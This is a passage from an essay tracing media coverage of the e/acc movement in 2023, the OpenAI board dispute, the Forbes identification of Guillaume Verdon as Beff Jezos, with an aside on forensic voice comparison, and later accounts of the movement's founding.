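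Four days after Roose's column, Émile Torres wrote in Truthdig that there was still "very little in the popular media" about accelerationists. Torres drew on the founders' posts and their interviews with other people, and called the quarrel between e/acc and the effective altruists who worried about AI a "family dispute". Torres would put the two movements an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet square. AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, would be three feet from both.

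Julia Steinberg, an intern at The Free Press, interviewed several supporters and sympathizers for her 19 December article. In El Segundo, near Los Angeles, she met Augustus Doricko, the 23-year-old founder of a six-person cloud-seeding company. He described e/acc as his generation's revolt against a "death cult" of apocalyptic thinking, including about climate change. Chris Prucha of Notion considered himself an e/acc and said the movement was fighting a "two-front war" to save San Francisco and defeat the AI doomers. Antonio García Martínez, a technology founder and author, said e/acc reminded him of the industry he had joined in 2008. Steinberg also interviewed an opponent, Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who expects AI to kill everyone.

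Doricko's rain and Prucha's city have little to do with AI, but Steinberg presented e/acc as one side of an "ideological contest" over AI, in which e/acc's opponents had just lost control of OpenAI. She also reported that the founders' Spaces now attracted up to 10,000 listeners, but gave no source for the figure.

| Date in 2023 | Source | How the writer or headline described e/acc |
|---|---|---|
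| 28 July | Business Insider | An obscure theory |
| 7 September | The Irish Times | An obscure philosophy |
| 7 October | The Information | A cult and a movement taking over Silicon Valley |
| 10 November | Süddeutsche Zeitung | A faith with AI as its god |
| 19 November | Lichtenberg | The label of the accelerationist camp |
| By 27 November | Citation Needed | A competing ideology to effective altruism |
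| 10 December | Roose | A subculture in a battle with effective altruists |
| 14 December | Truthdig | One side of a family dispute |
| 19 December | The Free Press | One of two camps fighting over Silicon Valley's soul |

From November onward, reporters wrote less about e/acc's ideas and more about which side people were on. This made e/acc easier to cover, since readers could follow the conflict without understanding the physics. It probably also made the movement look bigger, because effective altruism had wealthy foundations and more than a decade of organizing behind it, and a group presented as its equal rival would seem substantial too.

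### What set off the coverage

Roose counts e/acc among the groups that emerged from "the AI boom of the past year". But e/acc began six months before ChatGPT was released, so the boom can't have caused it to form. The boom could explain its later growth, since popular posts about e/acc got far more likes in early 2023 than in October 2022. But the *Business Insider* article came almost eight months after ChatGPT's release, so reporters must have had some further reason to write about e/acc when they did.

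One possible cause is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published in late March 2023. It asked AI laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The New Atlantis reports that more than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a shorter statement that warned of human extinction. Nadia Asparouhova thinks e/acc's supporters were reacting to how strange it was for technologists to fear their own work.

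The letter gave them a specific proposal to oppose, but that spring's interest in e/acc had begun before it came out. Andreessen, Grimes and the *Moment of Zen* hosts had talked with the founders earlier in March, and the newest dated post in Know Your Meme's entry is from 10 March. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 that month, which would have drawn attention to any argument about AI. Press coverage began four months later.

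Andreessen's support is a better explanation for the timing. *Business Insider* put him in its headline, and *The Irish Times* named him and Garry Tan as its two examples. In June he had published a 7,000-word attack on AI "doomers", which *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) covered as news. Roose says he changed his mind about the "fringe novelty" because prominent people such as Andreessen started turning up in its Spaces a few months after he dismissed it. Reporters already followed Andreessen, and through him they could write about e/acc without knowing who its founders were.

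Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023, and Jones (2023) covered it the same day in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*. In about 5,200 words, Andreessen argued that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that these preventable deaths would be "a form of murder". He listed Jezos, bayeslord and Land among his "patron saints". The next day, a writer for Fortune (2023) called the text an "effective-accelerationist manifesto".

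MacColl's article had appeared nine days before the manifesto, however, and the *Business Insider* piece eleven weeks before, so Andreessen's text strengthened coverage that had already begun. Its separate effect on later articles is hard to measure, because Biden issued an executive order on AI safety at the end of October and the "Keep AI Open" party took place on 6 November, four days before the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* article.

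Coverage sped up after Altman's removal. Counting the *Fortune* article on the manifesto, at least five pieces appeared in the sixteen weeks from 28 July to 17 November, and at least eight in the next 32 days. These counts include only pieces that later writers cited or that survive with a date, so a fuller search would change both. The *Forbes* article of 1 December may also have prompted some of the later coverage, since only two of the eight pieces, Lichtenberg's and White's, came out before it. Torres and Steinberg began with the OpenAI dispute, but Santiago Cortés discussed the *Forbes* article without mentioning OpenAI's troubles. Roose opened with the party and, in the DT Next version, left out Altman's removal. The dispute seems to have prompted about half of the later pieces.

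### What happened at OpenAI

In the common account of the dispute, effective altruists on OpenAI's board fired Altman because he was moving too fast, and accelerationists brought him back four days later. As evidence for this account, Steinberg pointed out that two of the board members who removed Altman supported effective altruism. She also cited an unnamed source who told her that almost all of the 770 employees who had threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". She concluded that with Altman's return, "the e/accs are in control".

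Altman doesn't fit neatly into the accelerationist camp. Steinberg acknowledged that Altman didn't call himself e/acc, and Torres pointed out that he had asked for government regulation. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, is equally hard to classify, since he described himself as a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except the attempt to build human-level AI.

The employees' threat to leave is also poor evidence of what they believed. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped remove Altman, later signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified in a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Many employees could have signed for the same reason, or to protect their jobs and shares.

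Participants have since explained the board's decision to fire Altman mostly in terms of trust. Shear (2023) wrote on 20 November that he had checked the board's reasons before accepting the job, and that it had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". Lawyers later reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and according to Fortune (2024), they also found that a loss of trust had led to the removal. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who fired Altman, said that all four had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them. At the 2026 trial she described a "pattern of behavior" related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

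Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. That dates his doubts to November 2022 or earlier, when OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT and e/acc was a joke among a few hundred people on Twitter. It is therefore very unlikely that e/acc first turned him against Altman.

Safety played some part in the dispute. Toner told an interviewer that the conflict peaked after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that presented Anthropic's approach to AI safety more favorably than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Directors who believe that a company's product could be catastrophic will also be less willing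 to tolerate a chief executive they distrust. Toner and Sutskever were defending their own decision and had reason to present it as a matter of honesty. Shear was passing on what he had learned about a decision he hadn't made. But none of the three gave a reason that involved e/acc.

E/acc's best-documented role in the dispute was outside commentary. Andreessen and Jezos posted their version on X within two days, when, as Lichtenberg noted, the public still didn't know exactly why the board had acted. By the time fuller explanations came out, readers already saw the affair as a battle between two movements.

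### A warning from the Commerce Secretary

In March 2023, bayeslord had seen no sign that regulators were discussing AI accelerationism. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo mentioned it at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California, on the weekend of 2–3 December, according to The Washington Times (2023). Her remark is the earliest known mention of e/acc by a senior American official.

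The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* quotes Raimondo most fully. She said there was a view in Silicon Valley, "this 'move fast and break things,' effective acceleration", and added, "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous." She got the name slightly wrong and treated it as a synonym for "move fast and break things", an old Facebook motto. Steinberg quoted her without the motto and wrote that she had "damned e/acc", which makes a passing comment sound like a considered attack.

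The session was mainly about China. Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* (2023) covered Raimondo's appearance at length but didn't mention e/acc. It included her complaint that the bureau in charge of export controls had a budget of only $200 million, "the cost of a few fighter jets". The organizers released the recording on 20 December as Reagan Forum's *The Honorable Gina M. Raimondo* (2023).

Raimondo's Commerce Department was running much of the administration's AI policy, so her opinion of e/acc mattered more than most officials' would have. Dylan Dean, a software engineer, wrote in The National Interest that she had "railed against" the movement. He argued that if AI was really so dangerous, the United States had all the more reason to stay ahead of China. Raimondo also wanted to stay ahead, and had told the same audience that there was "no way" she would let China catch up.

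A week after the forum, Roose wrote that "officials in Washington" were warning about e/acc's growing influence. Raimondo is the only official later articles quote, and she had warned against an attitude to AI but had not mentioned e/acc's influence. Roose added that e/acc's supporters took the warnings as proof that "they had trolled the right people".

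## The Forbes identification of Guillaume Verdon

On Friday 1 December 2023, *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had left Google's parent company, Alphabet, to start an AI hardware company. Gina Raimondo warned against "effective acceleration" that same weekend. Verdon gave the fullest first-hand account of how reporters found him in an interview released four weeks later, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. His account may be biased because he was describing people who had exposed him, and he could know only second-hand what happened inside the magazine.

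### From the investors to the interview

Verdon had worked at X, Alphabet's laboratory for experimental projects (unrelated to the social network), where he said staff couldn't discuss their work even with other people at Google. He remained secretive after he left. According to him, nothing public linked his name to his new company, Extropic, and he had not told the public he was Jezos, but reporters connected him to both.

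Verdon learned about the Forbes story from his investors, whom reporters had contacted. The investors messaged him that it was coming out and asked what he was going to do. He found this "pretty scary", because investors are the nearest thing a start-up founder has to a boss. Reporters often call a company's backers to check facts, but these calls could also have revealed to a backer that the company's chief executive was insulting "decels" on X in the evenings.

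Verdon said that a first reporter had been working on the story "on the Thursday" without all the pieces, and that people at the magazine then compared notes, or "sensor fused" them, an engineering term for combining readings from several instruments. He gave no date, but the Thursday was probably 30 November, since the previous one was Thanksgiving. If so, the reporters put the last pieces together about a day before publication, though they could have started slower work, such as comparing recordings, much earlier.

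He mentioned three kinds of evidence. One was filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Companies that raise money privately usually have to send it a short notice listing their executives and directors. The notice could have linked Verdon to Extropic even if his public profiles didn't mention the company, but it couldn't have linked either of them to Jezos. He also said that reporters had looked at his "private Facebook account". He may have meant a locked account or just a personal one, and he didn't explain how the reporters got access to it.

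The third was his voice. Fridman said that reporters had made the match "primarily" by comparing Verdon's public talks with Jezos's audio on X. Verdon agreed about the comparison but immediately brought up the filings and Facebook. *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, Deana's newsletter from the following week, gives the two methods equal weight, as "voice forensics and web sleuthing".

Jezos had given the people trying to identify him some clues. Readers of the July notes could guess that one of the authors had studied physics, and in Spaces he talked about the frustrations of engineers at big technology companies. Thousands of people fit either description, but far fewer fit both and had also recently founded a company they wouldn't discuss.

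By then, Verdon said, the reporters "had me cornered". He decided to confirm that he was Jezos, mainly because he felt responsible for his company and wanted to get ahead of the story. He also gave *Forbes* an interview. In the parts that Santiago Cortés quotes, Verdon called himself "just a gentle Canadian" and said that Jezos's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified".

Some of Verdon's defenders thought he should not have talked to *Forbes*. Mike Solana wrote in *Thot Police* that Verdon had given the interview under "extreme emotional duress" and should have refused. Solana argued that Emily Baker-White, who wrote the article, would then have had only an unverified name, a few unimpressed professors and an insinuation of racism, and that Verdon would have looked like a victim. He may have looked like one, but editors who already had the filings and a voice comparison would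 probably have published anyway, and Verdon would have lost the chance to introduce his company himself.

### What a voice comparison can show

A recording can make it more or less likely that a particular person was speaking, but it carries no unique mark that would let an expert match it to another recording and name the speaker. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of eight decades of research, rejects the common comparison of voices to fingerprints, because one person's voice changes with mood, health, age, audience and microphone, and different people's voices overlap.

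Specialists therefore compare how probable the features of the disputed recording would be if the known person made it with how probable they would be if somebody else did. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, work through a case with simulated data. The average pitch of a disputed recording is 99 hertz (vibrations per second). The suspect's recordings fall between 90 and 100 hertz with a probability of 0.036, and those of other adult men with a probability of 0.0066, so the likelihood ratio is 0.036 ÷ 0.0066, or about 5.5. The second probability matters as much as the first, because a shared pitch is weaker evidence when it is common. Two recordings that share a pitch of 70 hertz are much stronger evidence than two that share the more typical male pitch of 120 hertz, since so few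 men speak that low.

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 doesn't mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely than not to be the speaker. It measures how far the recording should shift an opinion that someone already holds on other grounds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the suspect is the speaker before anyone considers the voice, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. *Multi-source Domain Adaptation for Text-independent Forensic Speaker Recognition* (2022) says that an expert in court should supply only the likelihood ratio and leave both sets of odds to the judge or jury. Magazine editors have no judge or jury to rely on, so they have to judge the prior odds themselves, even if they never think of them in those terms.

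Suppose a comparison gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. (The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from the *Forbes* investigation.) If 10,000 people are equally likely to be the speaker, the prior odds on any one of them are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 9,999, a probability of 1,000 ÷ 10,999, or about 9%. If other clues have already cut the pool to ten equally likely people, the prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 9, and the probability is about 99%.

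| People who could be the speaker (invented) | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that it is the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1,000 to 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 to 99 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 1,000 to 9 | 99% |

The 9% figure is low despite the strong match because the pool is large. If the real speaker would always match this well and one other person in 1,000 would match by chance, then about ten of the 9,999 other people would match, and the suspect would be one of roughly eleven candidates. In a pool of ten, a chance match would be unlikely.

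This is why the biographical clues mattered. Cutting a pool from 10,000 people to ten raises the odds that a match is correct by a factor of about 1,100, slightly more than the voice does in this example. Reporters who had only the recordings and a list of everyone in the technology industry would have had good reason not to name the closest match.

If reporters misread a clue and excluded the real speaker from the pool, the calculation could make them very confident about the wrong man. They also have to avoid counting the same fact twice. If they narrowed the pool to French Canadians because of the speaker's accent, an analyst would then have to compare his voice with those of other French Canadians, since comparing it with those of men in general would count the accent again.

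The recordings were also difficult to compare because a prepared talk to a scientific audience and a late-night argument on X differ in style, microphone and sound quality. Morrison and Enzinger explain that such differences can make one person sound like two people, or mask differences between two speakers. Yang and colleagues recommend that analysts first test their method on recordings made in similar conditions to learn how often it goes wrong.

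Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos, but this is only weak evidence that the voice comparison was reliable, because the reporters might have identified him from the other clues alone.

### Extropic's announcement

On Monday 4 December, three days after the article, Extropic (2023) announced a $14.1 million seed round. Verdon had founded the company in 2022, the year e/acc began. Its chief technology officer, Trevor McCourt, had helped him create Google's software for combining quantum computing with machine learning, and another senior colleague had designed quantum computers at Amazon and IBM. According to the announcement, the team had given up on quantum computers because the technology kept seeming further away, although The Free Press called Extropic a quantum computing start-up.

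The company planned to build chips for generative AI, which produces text and images. Ordinary chips use energy to suppress the small random fluctuations in their circuits. Extropic wanted to use those fluctuations instead, on the theory that this could make AI cheaper to run. The announcement doesn't explain how. BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic* described it as "cryptic" and light on technical details.

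The funding announcement is written in Beff Jezos's style, though it never mentions him or e/acc. It opens with an "incoming transmission from the future" and calls the funding a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine", a phrase Jezos had used in a Twitter Space in March. Verdon told Fridman that his thinking about thermodynamics had influenced both projects. Anyone who read the July notes alongside the announcement could have guessed that the same person wrote both.

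The *Forbes* article at least partly forced the timing of the disclosure. Verdon said that he and his colleagues "ended up disclosing" the company and some of its leadership because of it. The article can't have prompted the fundraising, because the company could not have signed up more than two dozen investors over a weekend. The money came from the venture capital firm Kindred Ventures, several other funds and many individuals. Deana reported that Verdon had earlier paid for the start-up with profits from NFTs (digital collectibles).

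The individual investors included Garry Tan, Chris Prucha and Amjad Masad, all already involved with e/acc, and Balaji Srinivasan. The July notes had promoted Srinivasan's idea of network states. Marc Andreessen isn't on the list. The announcement doesn't give investment dates, so it can't show whether Tan, for example, supported the movement before he invested in its founder's company.

### Whether the public needed to know

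*Forbes* justified naming Verdon by citing the public interest. He recalled becoming alarmed at those words. Solana, who had seen some of Baker-White's emails, wrote that Baker-White and her editors had discussed the matter and decided that the article was in the public interest. American law generally lets the press publish a person's real name, although Verdon had believed that doxxing was illegal. The dispute was therefore mostly about ethics.

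Verdon and Solana both argued that Jezos wasn't important enough to identify. The account had just reached 50,000 followers. Solana added that the company was young and that e/acc was "not even a movement", only a funny meme in favor of technology. He thought the real targets were Tan and Andreessen, who had publicly liked e/acc, and that the article was a warning to other pseudonymous posters associated with them. He offered no evidence for this motive. In the emails, as he describes them, editors discuss the public interest and don't mention Andreessen.

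Follower count is also a poor measure of influence because it ignores who the followers are. Andreessen had named Jezos as one of his "patron saints" in October, and Sam Altman had joked with him in public. Verdon told Fridman that many executives of AI companies "really cared what our community thought" about their next moves, as part of an argument that a pseudonym had let him tell powerful people the truth. But if executives were watching him that closely, it is hard to maintain that his identity was of no public interest. He may have exaggerated his importance when speaking to Fridman, or understated it when he complained about the threshold.

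Verdon's company, Extropic, is a stronger reason to name him than his following is. As Jezos, he campaigned against regulating AI while running a company that hoped to sell hardware to people building it. Some of Jezos's best-known admirers had invested in Extropic. Verdon said he had created the account so that people would judge his ideas without regard to his job or past achievements. That is a fair way to judge an argument about entropy, but Jezos also made claims about other people's motives, accusing large AI companies of using fears about safety to win rules that would shut out competitors. A reader weighing that accusation would want to know that it came from someone starting an AI company.

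A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and *Forbes* could have reported this one without printing Jezos's real name by saying that he ran an AI hardware start-up with well-known backers. That would have told readers most of what they needed, though people in the industry could soon have worked out who he was. Naming the company or its investors would in effect have identified him.

Solana also defended pseudonyms in general, regardless of how powerful Jezos was. He noted that the founders of the United States had argued over its constitution under invented names. In recent years, he wrote, people had suffered serious consequences for dissenting in public on subjects from public health to crime, and some had turned to anonymous accounts to say things that proved valuable. Verdon said he had found that watching what he said also limited what he thought, and that the pseudonym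 freed him to try out ideas.

His best argument was that if reporters may name anyone who gathers enough followers, a pseudonym protects people only while few are listening. Critics of powerful institutions would lose their anonymity just as they began to have an effect, and those institutions would know whom to pressure. This is a serious objection to a rule based on audience size, but a weaker one to a rule based on hidden interests, which a lone engineer criticizing an employer would usually not have.

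By then, Verdon also needed the protection of a pseudonym less than many of his followers did, because he no longer worked for a large company that could fire him for a tweet. Some of the people who posted alongside him still worked for such companies, and if the article frightened them into silence, Solana's concern was justified whatever the editors intended.

Fridman also raised the difficulty that language models could soon run large numbers of convincing anonymous accounts, which a rule protecting every pseudonym would also protect. Solana agreed that requiring real names would solve the problem of bots, but he thought the drawbacks were too great. Verdon didn't accept that bots were a problem. He thought AI systems would eventually make good points about how to run civilization and should have free speech too.

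Solana was also angry about how the article treated Nick Land, whom Baker-White described as discredited for embracing racism and the alt-right. Solana read this as an attempt to link Jezos with white supremacy, and said that no post by Jezos supported such a link. The passage he quotes describes Land's views, not Verdon's. The founders did borrow Land's theory of capitalism, but a hurried reader could easily have thought they had borrowed his views on race.

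### Consent and the word "doxxing"

Some of the dispute took place in Community Notes, where volunteers on X propose short corrections to other people's posts. Volunteers rate one another's proposals, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

One proposed note, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), was about a post implying that Jezos had agreed to be interviewed before *Forbes* knew who he was. The volunteer called this incorrect and wrote that the magazine had gone "to great lengths to dox this individual without his consent". Solana mentions a similar claim by the journalist William Tuton, who thought Verdon had been complicit in his own unmasking. The note may have been a reply to Tuton's post or a similar one. One user rated the note helpful on 4 December, but this doesn't show whether X ever displayed it.

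Verdon's account matches the note's order of events, in which the reporters identified him before he talked. He was willing to be quoted once they knew who he was, but the interview doesn't show that he was willing to be identified. He told Fridman that his two identities had merged "more or less without my consent". He may have said "more or less" because he made the final announcement himself.

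Another volunteer proposed a note that called the article "doxing" by definition, meaning the publication of personally identifiable information online without consent. The note still needed more ratings four and a half hours later, according to Birdwatch Archive. A third volunteer had earlier agreed that *Forbes* had doxxed someone and that this was bad, but objected to adding a note. In a comment also kept by Birdwatch Archive, the volunteer wrote that nothing in the post was misleading, so the criticism belonged in a reply. That seems right, since the system exists to correct misleading posts and the article gave the correct name.

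People also disagreed about what "doxxing" meant. Fridman, who was sympathetic, had thought it meant revealing where somebody lives. Solana answered people who used it that way with dictionary definitions that include revealing a name. Mollman (2023) avoided choosing, writing in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* that *Forbes* had published an article "identifying (or 'doxing')" Verdon.

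The narrow definition reflects a real difference between publishing an address and publishing a name, because a stranger with an address can turn up at the door. The broad definition includes names because a name is often all a stranger needs to find the address. But it also covers a newspaper that names a secret political donor, which many people would applaud, so calling the article doxxing doesn't settle whether *Forbes* was wrong to publish it. Solana thought the argument over the word mostly distracted people from that question.

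### After the article

On 8 December, Verdon discussed the identification publicly on Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). He appeared with bayeslord and the rest of the group from the March *Moment of Zen* episode, joined by Antonio García Martínez. They spent about 14 minutes on how reporters had found him and why journalists should get to decide who stays anonymous, then another hour or so on AI, cryptocurrency, Extropic and the future of e/acc. That same week, Verdon turned down Roose's request for an interview. He had evidently become more careful about whom he talked to, as Solana had advised.

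The Fridman interview came out on 29 December, shortly after one with Jeff Bezos. Fridman said that the order was deliberate. The next day *Fortune* ran Mollman's article, which quoted Verdon's opinion that billionaires such as Musk and Bezos had earned the right to direct space exploration. Four weeks after *Forbes* identified him, a business magazine was quoting him, under both names, on a subject that had little to do with AI regulation.

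His following grew too. By his own account, he had about 50,000 followers just before the article, and Solana gave the same figure the day after it. Santiago Cortés later reported 67,100, an increase of about 17,000, or 34%. Her newsletter is undated, but it links to news of job cuts that Spotify announced on 4 December, so her figure came at least three days after the article. She shortened his handle to "@BeffJezos" but clearly meant the same account.

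The article must have brought him some of the 17,000 new followers, since it put his name and handle in front of people who had never heard of him. But the account was already growing, as his remark about having "just reached" 50,000 suggests, and nobody seems to have published its daily figures for November. Without them, there is no way to tell how many followers he would have gained that week anyway.

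Other events around then included the end of the fight over OpenAI, less than two weeks before the article, and Raimondo's warning that same weekend. Extropic's announcement on the Monday gave the technology press a reason to write about him unrelated to his pseudonym. Deana also noticed a backlash against *Forbes*, and some people probably followed Jezos to show which side they were on, which would be an unintended effect of the article.

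Roose wrote on 10 December that the unmasking had removed some of e/acc's mystique but "didn't seem to dampen followers' enthusiasm". He knew the movement well enough for his impression to count, but he was writing only nine days after the article and had no figures. The growth in followers is consistent with his impression, although people also follow accounts out of curiosity or dislike.

Verdon kept speaking publicly for at least the first month after the article. Any effect on less prominent supporters would be much harder to detect, because people who decide not to post leave no record of it. His co-founder stayed anonymous and joined the *Upstream* conversation as bayeslord. When Fridman asked Verdon whether he was also bayeslord, Verdon said no and hoped that his friend would stay anonymous forever.

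## Later accounts of the founding compared with the early record

Since *Forbes* named him, Guillaume Verdon has told the story of e/acc's founding several times under his own name. The longest version is in his December 2023 conversation with Lex Fridman. He gave a shorter one to the investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, and another to the makers of a documentary about AI. The film is by the physicist Steve Hsu, with John Greer and Lei Huang, according to Manifold's *Machine God*. Hsu also released the documentary conversation on his podcast, as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. It probably took place in mid-2026, four years after the first e/acc tweets, because Verdon discusses Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as recent news.

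### From black holes to a basement

Verdon trained as a theoretical physicist and hoped to find the few equations that describe the whole universe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled a "crisis of faith" in which he decided that people would understand more with the help of machines than with pen and paper. He moved from studying black holes to quantum computing, and at the University of Waterloo he and several others started the quantum machine learning software he later worked on at Google. He told Hsu's colleagues that he was then "ripped out of grad school" and put to work beside Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Lonsdale describes Verdon's role at Alphabet's X as quantum deep learning lead.

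After about eight years in quantum computing, he changed direction again. He had studied the very small and the very large, and decided he had neglected the scales in between, those of proteins, gases and living things, where thermodynamics matters most. He dates this change to the end of his time at Alphabet. In December 2023 he said thermodynamics had connected his work as a scientist with his life as Beff Jezos for "the past year and a half", which means since about June 2022. That fits the early texts, since the May post draws on Nick Land instead and the July notes begin with thermodynamics.

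Verdon has said he opened the anonymous account because of the secrecy at Google's X and the isolation of the Covid pandemic. On Manifold, he said that he "felt watched" under his own name and was losing his mind with nothing to do but think. He chose the name Beff Jezos partly as "perfect cover", so that anyone trying to guess his employer would think of Amazon and not Google. Only Verdon can confirm these motives, but they are ordinary ones. Nadia Asparouhova describes other technology workers who used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work.

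Verdon told Fridman that e/acc "technically" started in a basement, because he had left his job, moved in with his parents, sold his car, given up his apartment and bought about $100,000 worth of GPUs. Within seconds, Fridman changed the figure, calling this the heroic story of a man in a basement "with 100 GPUs".

Verdon's time in the basement may date from July 2022 rather than May. He opened the Twitter account while he worked at Google. He said on Manifold that he wrote the July notes around the time he founded his company, in "the last two weeks of vacation" he expected to have for at least ten years, because he wanted to "try my hand at philosophy". The notes, which he and bayeslord called "quickly put together", support his account of writing them quickly. But he doesn't give the date he left Alphabet in any of his interviews. If he still worked there on 31 May, e/acc began as a well-paid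 Google engineer's hobby, before his time in the basement.

### Two founders or four

The tweet that announced the new philosophy named four people, but by March 2023 podcast hosts were introducing only two of them as the founders.

| Date | Source | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | @creatine_cycle's tweet | Himself, swarthy, Jezos and bayeslord |
| 10 July 2022 | July notes | swarthy, for the original post |
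| 11 March 2023 | Moment of Zen | bayeslord and Jezos, as founders |
| 8 December 2023 | Upstream | Jezos and bayeslord, as co-founders |
| 29 December 2023 | Fridman's introduction | Verdon, as creator |
| 29 December 2023 | Verdon, to Fridman | Himself and bayeslord, as co-founders |
| 9 February 2024 | Upstream | bayeslord, as "e/acc founder" |
| Mid-2026 | Manifold's introduction | Verdon, as the founder |

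The version with two founders is therefore nine months older than the *Forbes* article, so Verdon didn't invent it after he became famous. It probably arose because the other two were no longer around. In the Space with Marc Andreessen on 3 March 2023, according to diyhpl.us, Jezos mentioned meeting bayeslord and "a few other guys", and another speaker joked that Zesty (swarthy) was "lost to the wind". Jezos and bayeslord kept hosting Spaces and giving interviews, so anyone who wanted to talk to a founder met one of them.

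Bayeslord discussed the movement's foundations with Asparouhova in February 2024 on Upstream's *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024). Neither swarthy nor @creatine_cycle seems to have published an account of the founding since 2022. This matters most for swarthy, who wrote the earliest surviving tweet to use the name and published the first long text. Everything known about his intentions comes from what he wrote that week and what his friends said about him later.

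In his 2026 interview, Verdon said that he, bayeslord and "some other folks" had "kinda just decided to write down some notes" after a long Twitter Space, and that these notes became the original May blog post. In March 2023 bayeslord had told a similar story about notes from a Space at 2 AM, but did not say which text they became. The two accounts suggest that swarthy was writing up a group conversation, although he published the post in his own newsletter. But Verdon and bayeslord are friends who have told this story in each other's company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

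E/acc had four founders if the term covers everyone who took part in the launch, and two if it covers only those who built the movement that Andreessen and the press discovered in 2023. Verdon usually says there were two. His interviewers sometimes name him as the sole founder, which fits neither definition. He corrected Fridman's introduction by calling bayeslord "my co-founder".

### Joke or plan

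On Fridman's podcast, Verdon said he had felt a responsibility to "engineer a movement of viral optimism" and that the jokes were "purposefully camouflaged". The memes carried serious ideas, and people who cared about their status didn't want to be seen arguing with a cartoon frog, so the movement could grow without much opposition.

In March 2023, bayeslord explained that the founders had written too little for critics to attack, and said the idea's spread had surprised them. His account implies a lucky accident, whereas Verdon described the founders' joking as a deliberate disguise. The two explanations could both be right, since they concern different things, how little the founders wrote and how much they joked.

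By March 2023, nine months after the launch and nine months before the *Forbes* article, Verdon was already explaining e/acc both as something designed and as trolling. In the same Space as bayeslord's remark, he said e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity", meaning an idea built to spread and to beat rival ideas. He also said that "we decided to troll" effective altruists.

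No surviving record from 2022 mentions a plan of this kind. The first tweets were casual, and Verdon later admitted to The New Atlantis that his own announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". But it also invited readers to join, and in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* he and bayeslord referred to the "formalization of effective accelerationism as a philosophy". These are signs of ambition, but they don't show that the movement was engineered.

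Most likely, four friends launched a joke about something they partly meant, noticed that people liked it, and then worked out why. The two who stayed began to do deliberately what had first worked by chance. By 2026 Verdon had a detailed theory of the method, and he said on Manifold that social media rewards both violent agreement and violent disagreement, which pushes opinion toward two extremes. He therefore took the position furthest from the dominant one and argued for it through an "instrumental character" called Beff Jezos, in up to 100 tweets a day, because hardly anyone reads a long and careful post.

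Private messages from the spring of 2022 could show whether he had this theory at the start. Without them, the tweet he posted at 3:20 a.m. on 1 June, telling people to help unleash the beast or get out of the way, could reflect either the theory or an engineer's annoyance.

### Optimism and its opponents

Verdon told Fridman that in late 2021 and early 2022 people had come to expect a future worse than the present, and that algorithms were spreading this pessimism. He considered this dangerous because he believes in "hyperstition", a term for ideas that help to make themselves true by changing how people behave. On this view, if enough engineers expect disaster, they will stop building the things that would prevent it. Lonsdale similarly presents e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to movements that spread distrust of technology. In The Last Invention, a podcast series that began in October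 2025, Verdon describes a "somewhat contagious pessimism throughout society".

The first tweets had a narrower focus. On 1 June 2022 Verdon complained of "technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be the gatekeepers of AI, without mentioning anyone's mood. In his earliest detailed recollection, from March 2023, he gave both motives. He said that friends of his had become depressed about the future after reading Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, that he had heard of suicides among friends, and that he wanted to spread something positive. He also said that the group had started by "ripping on" effective altruists, AI safety and "hall monitors" who wanted to control other people's lives, and that "we bonded over that".

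These motives are compatible, since someone who thinks a group of writers has driven his friends to despair will probably also resent their influence over AI. The later interviews mostly change the emphasis, putting the hope first, but the hostility is still plain in them. Verdon told Fridman that safety was "the perfect cover" for centralizing power, and Asparouhova quotes bayeslord saying he valued work on making AI reliable but wanted the "apocalyptoids" to lose.

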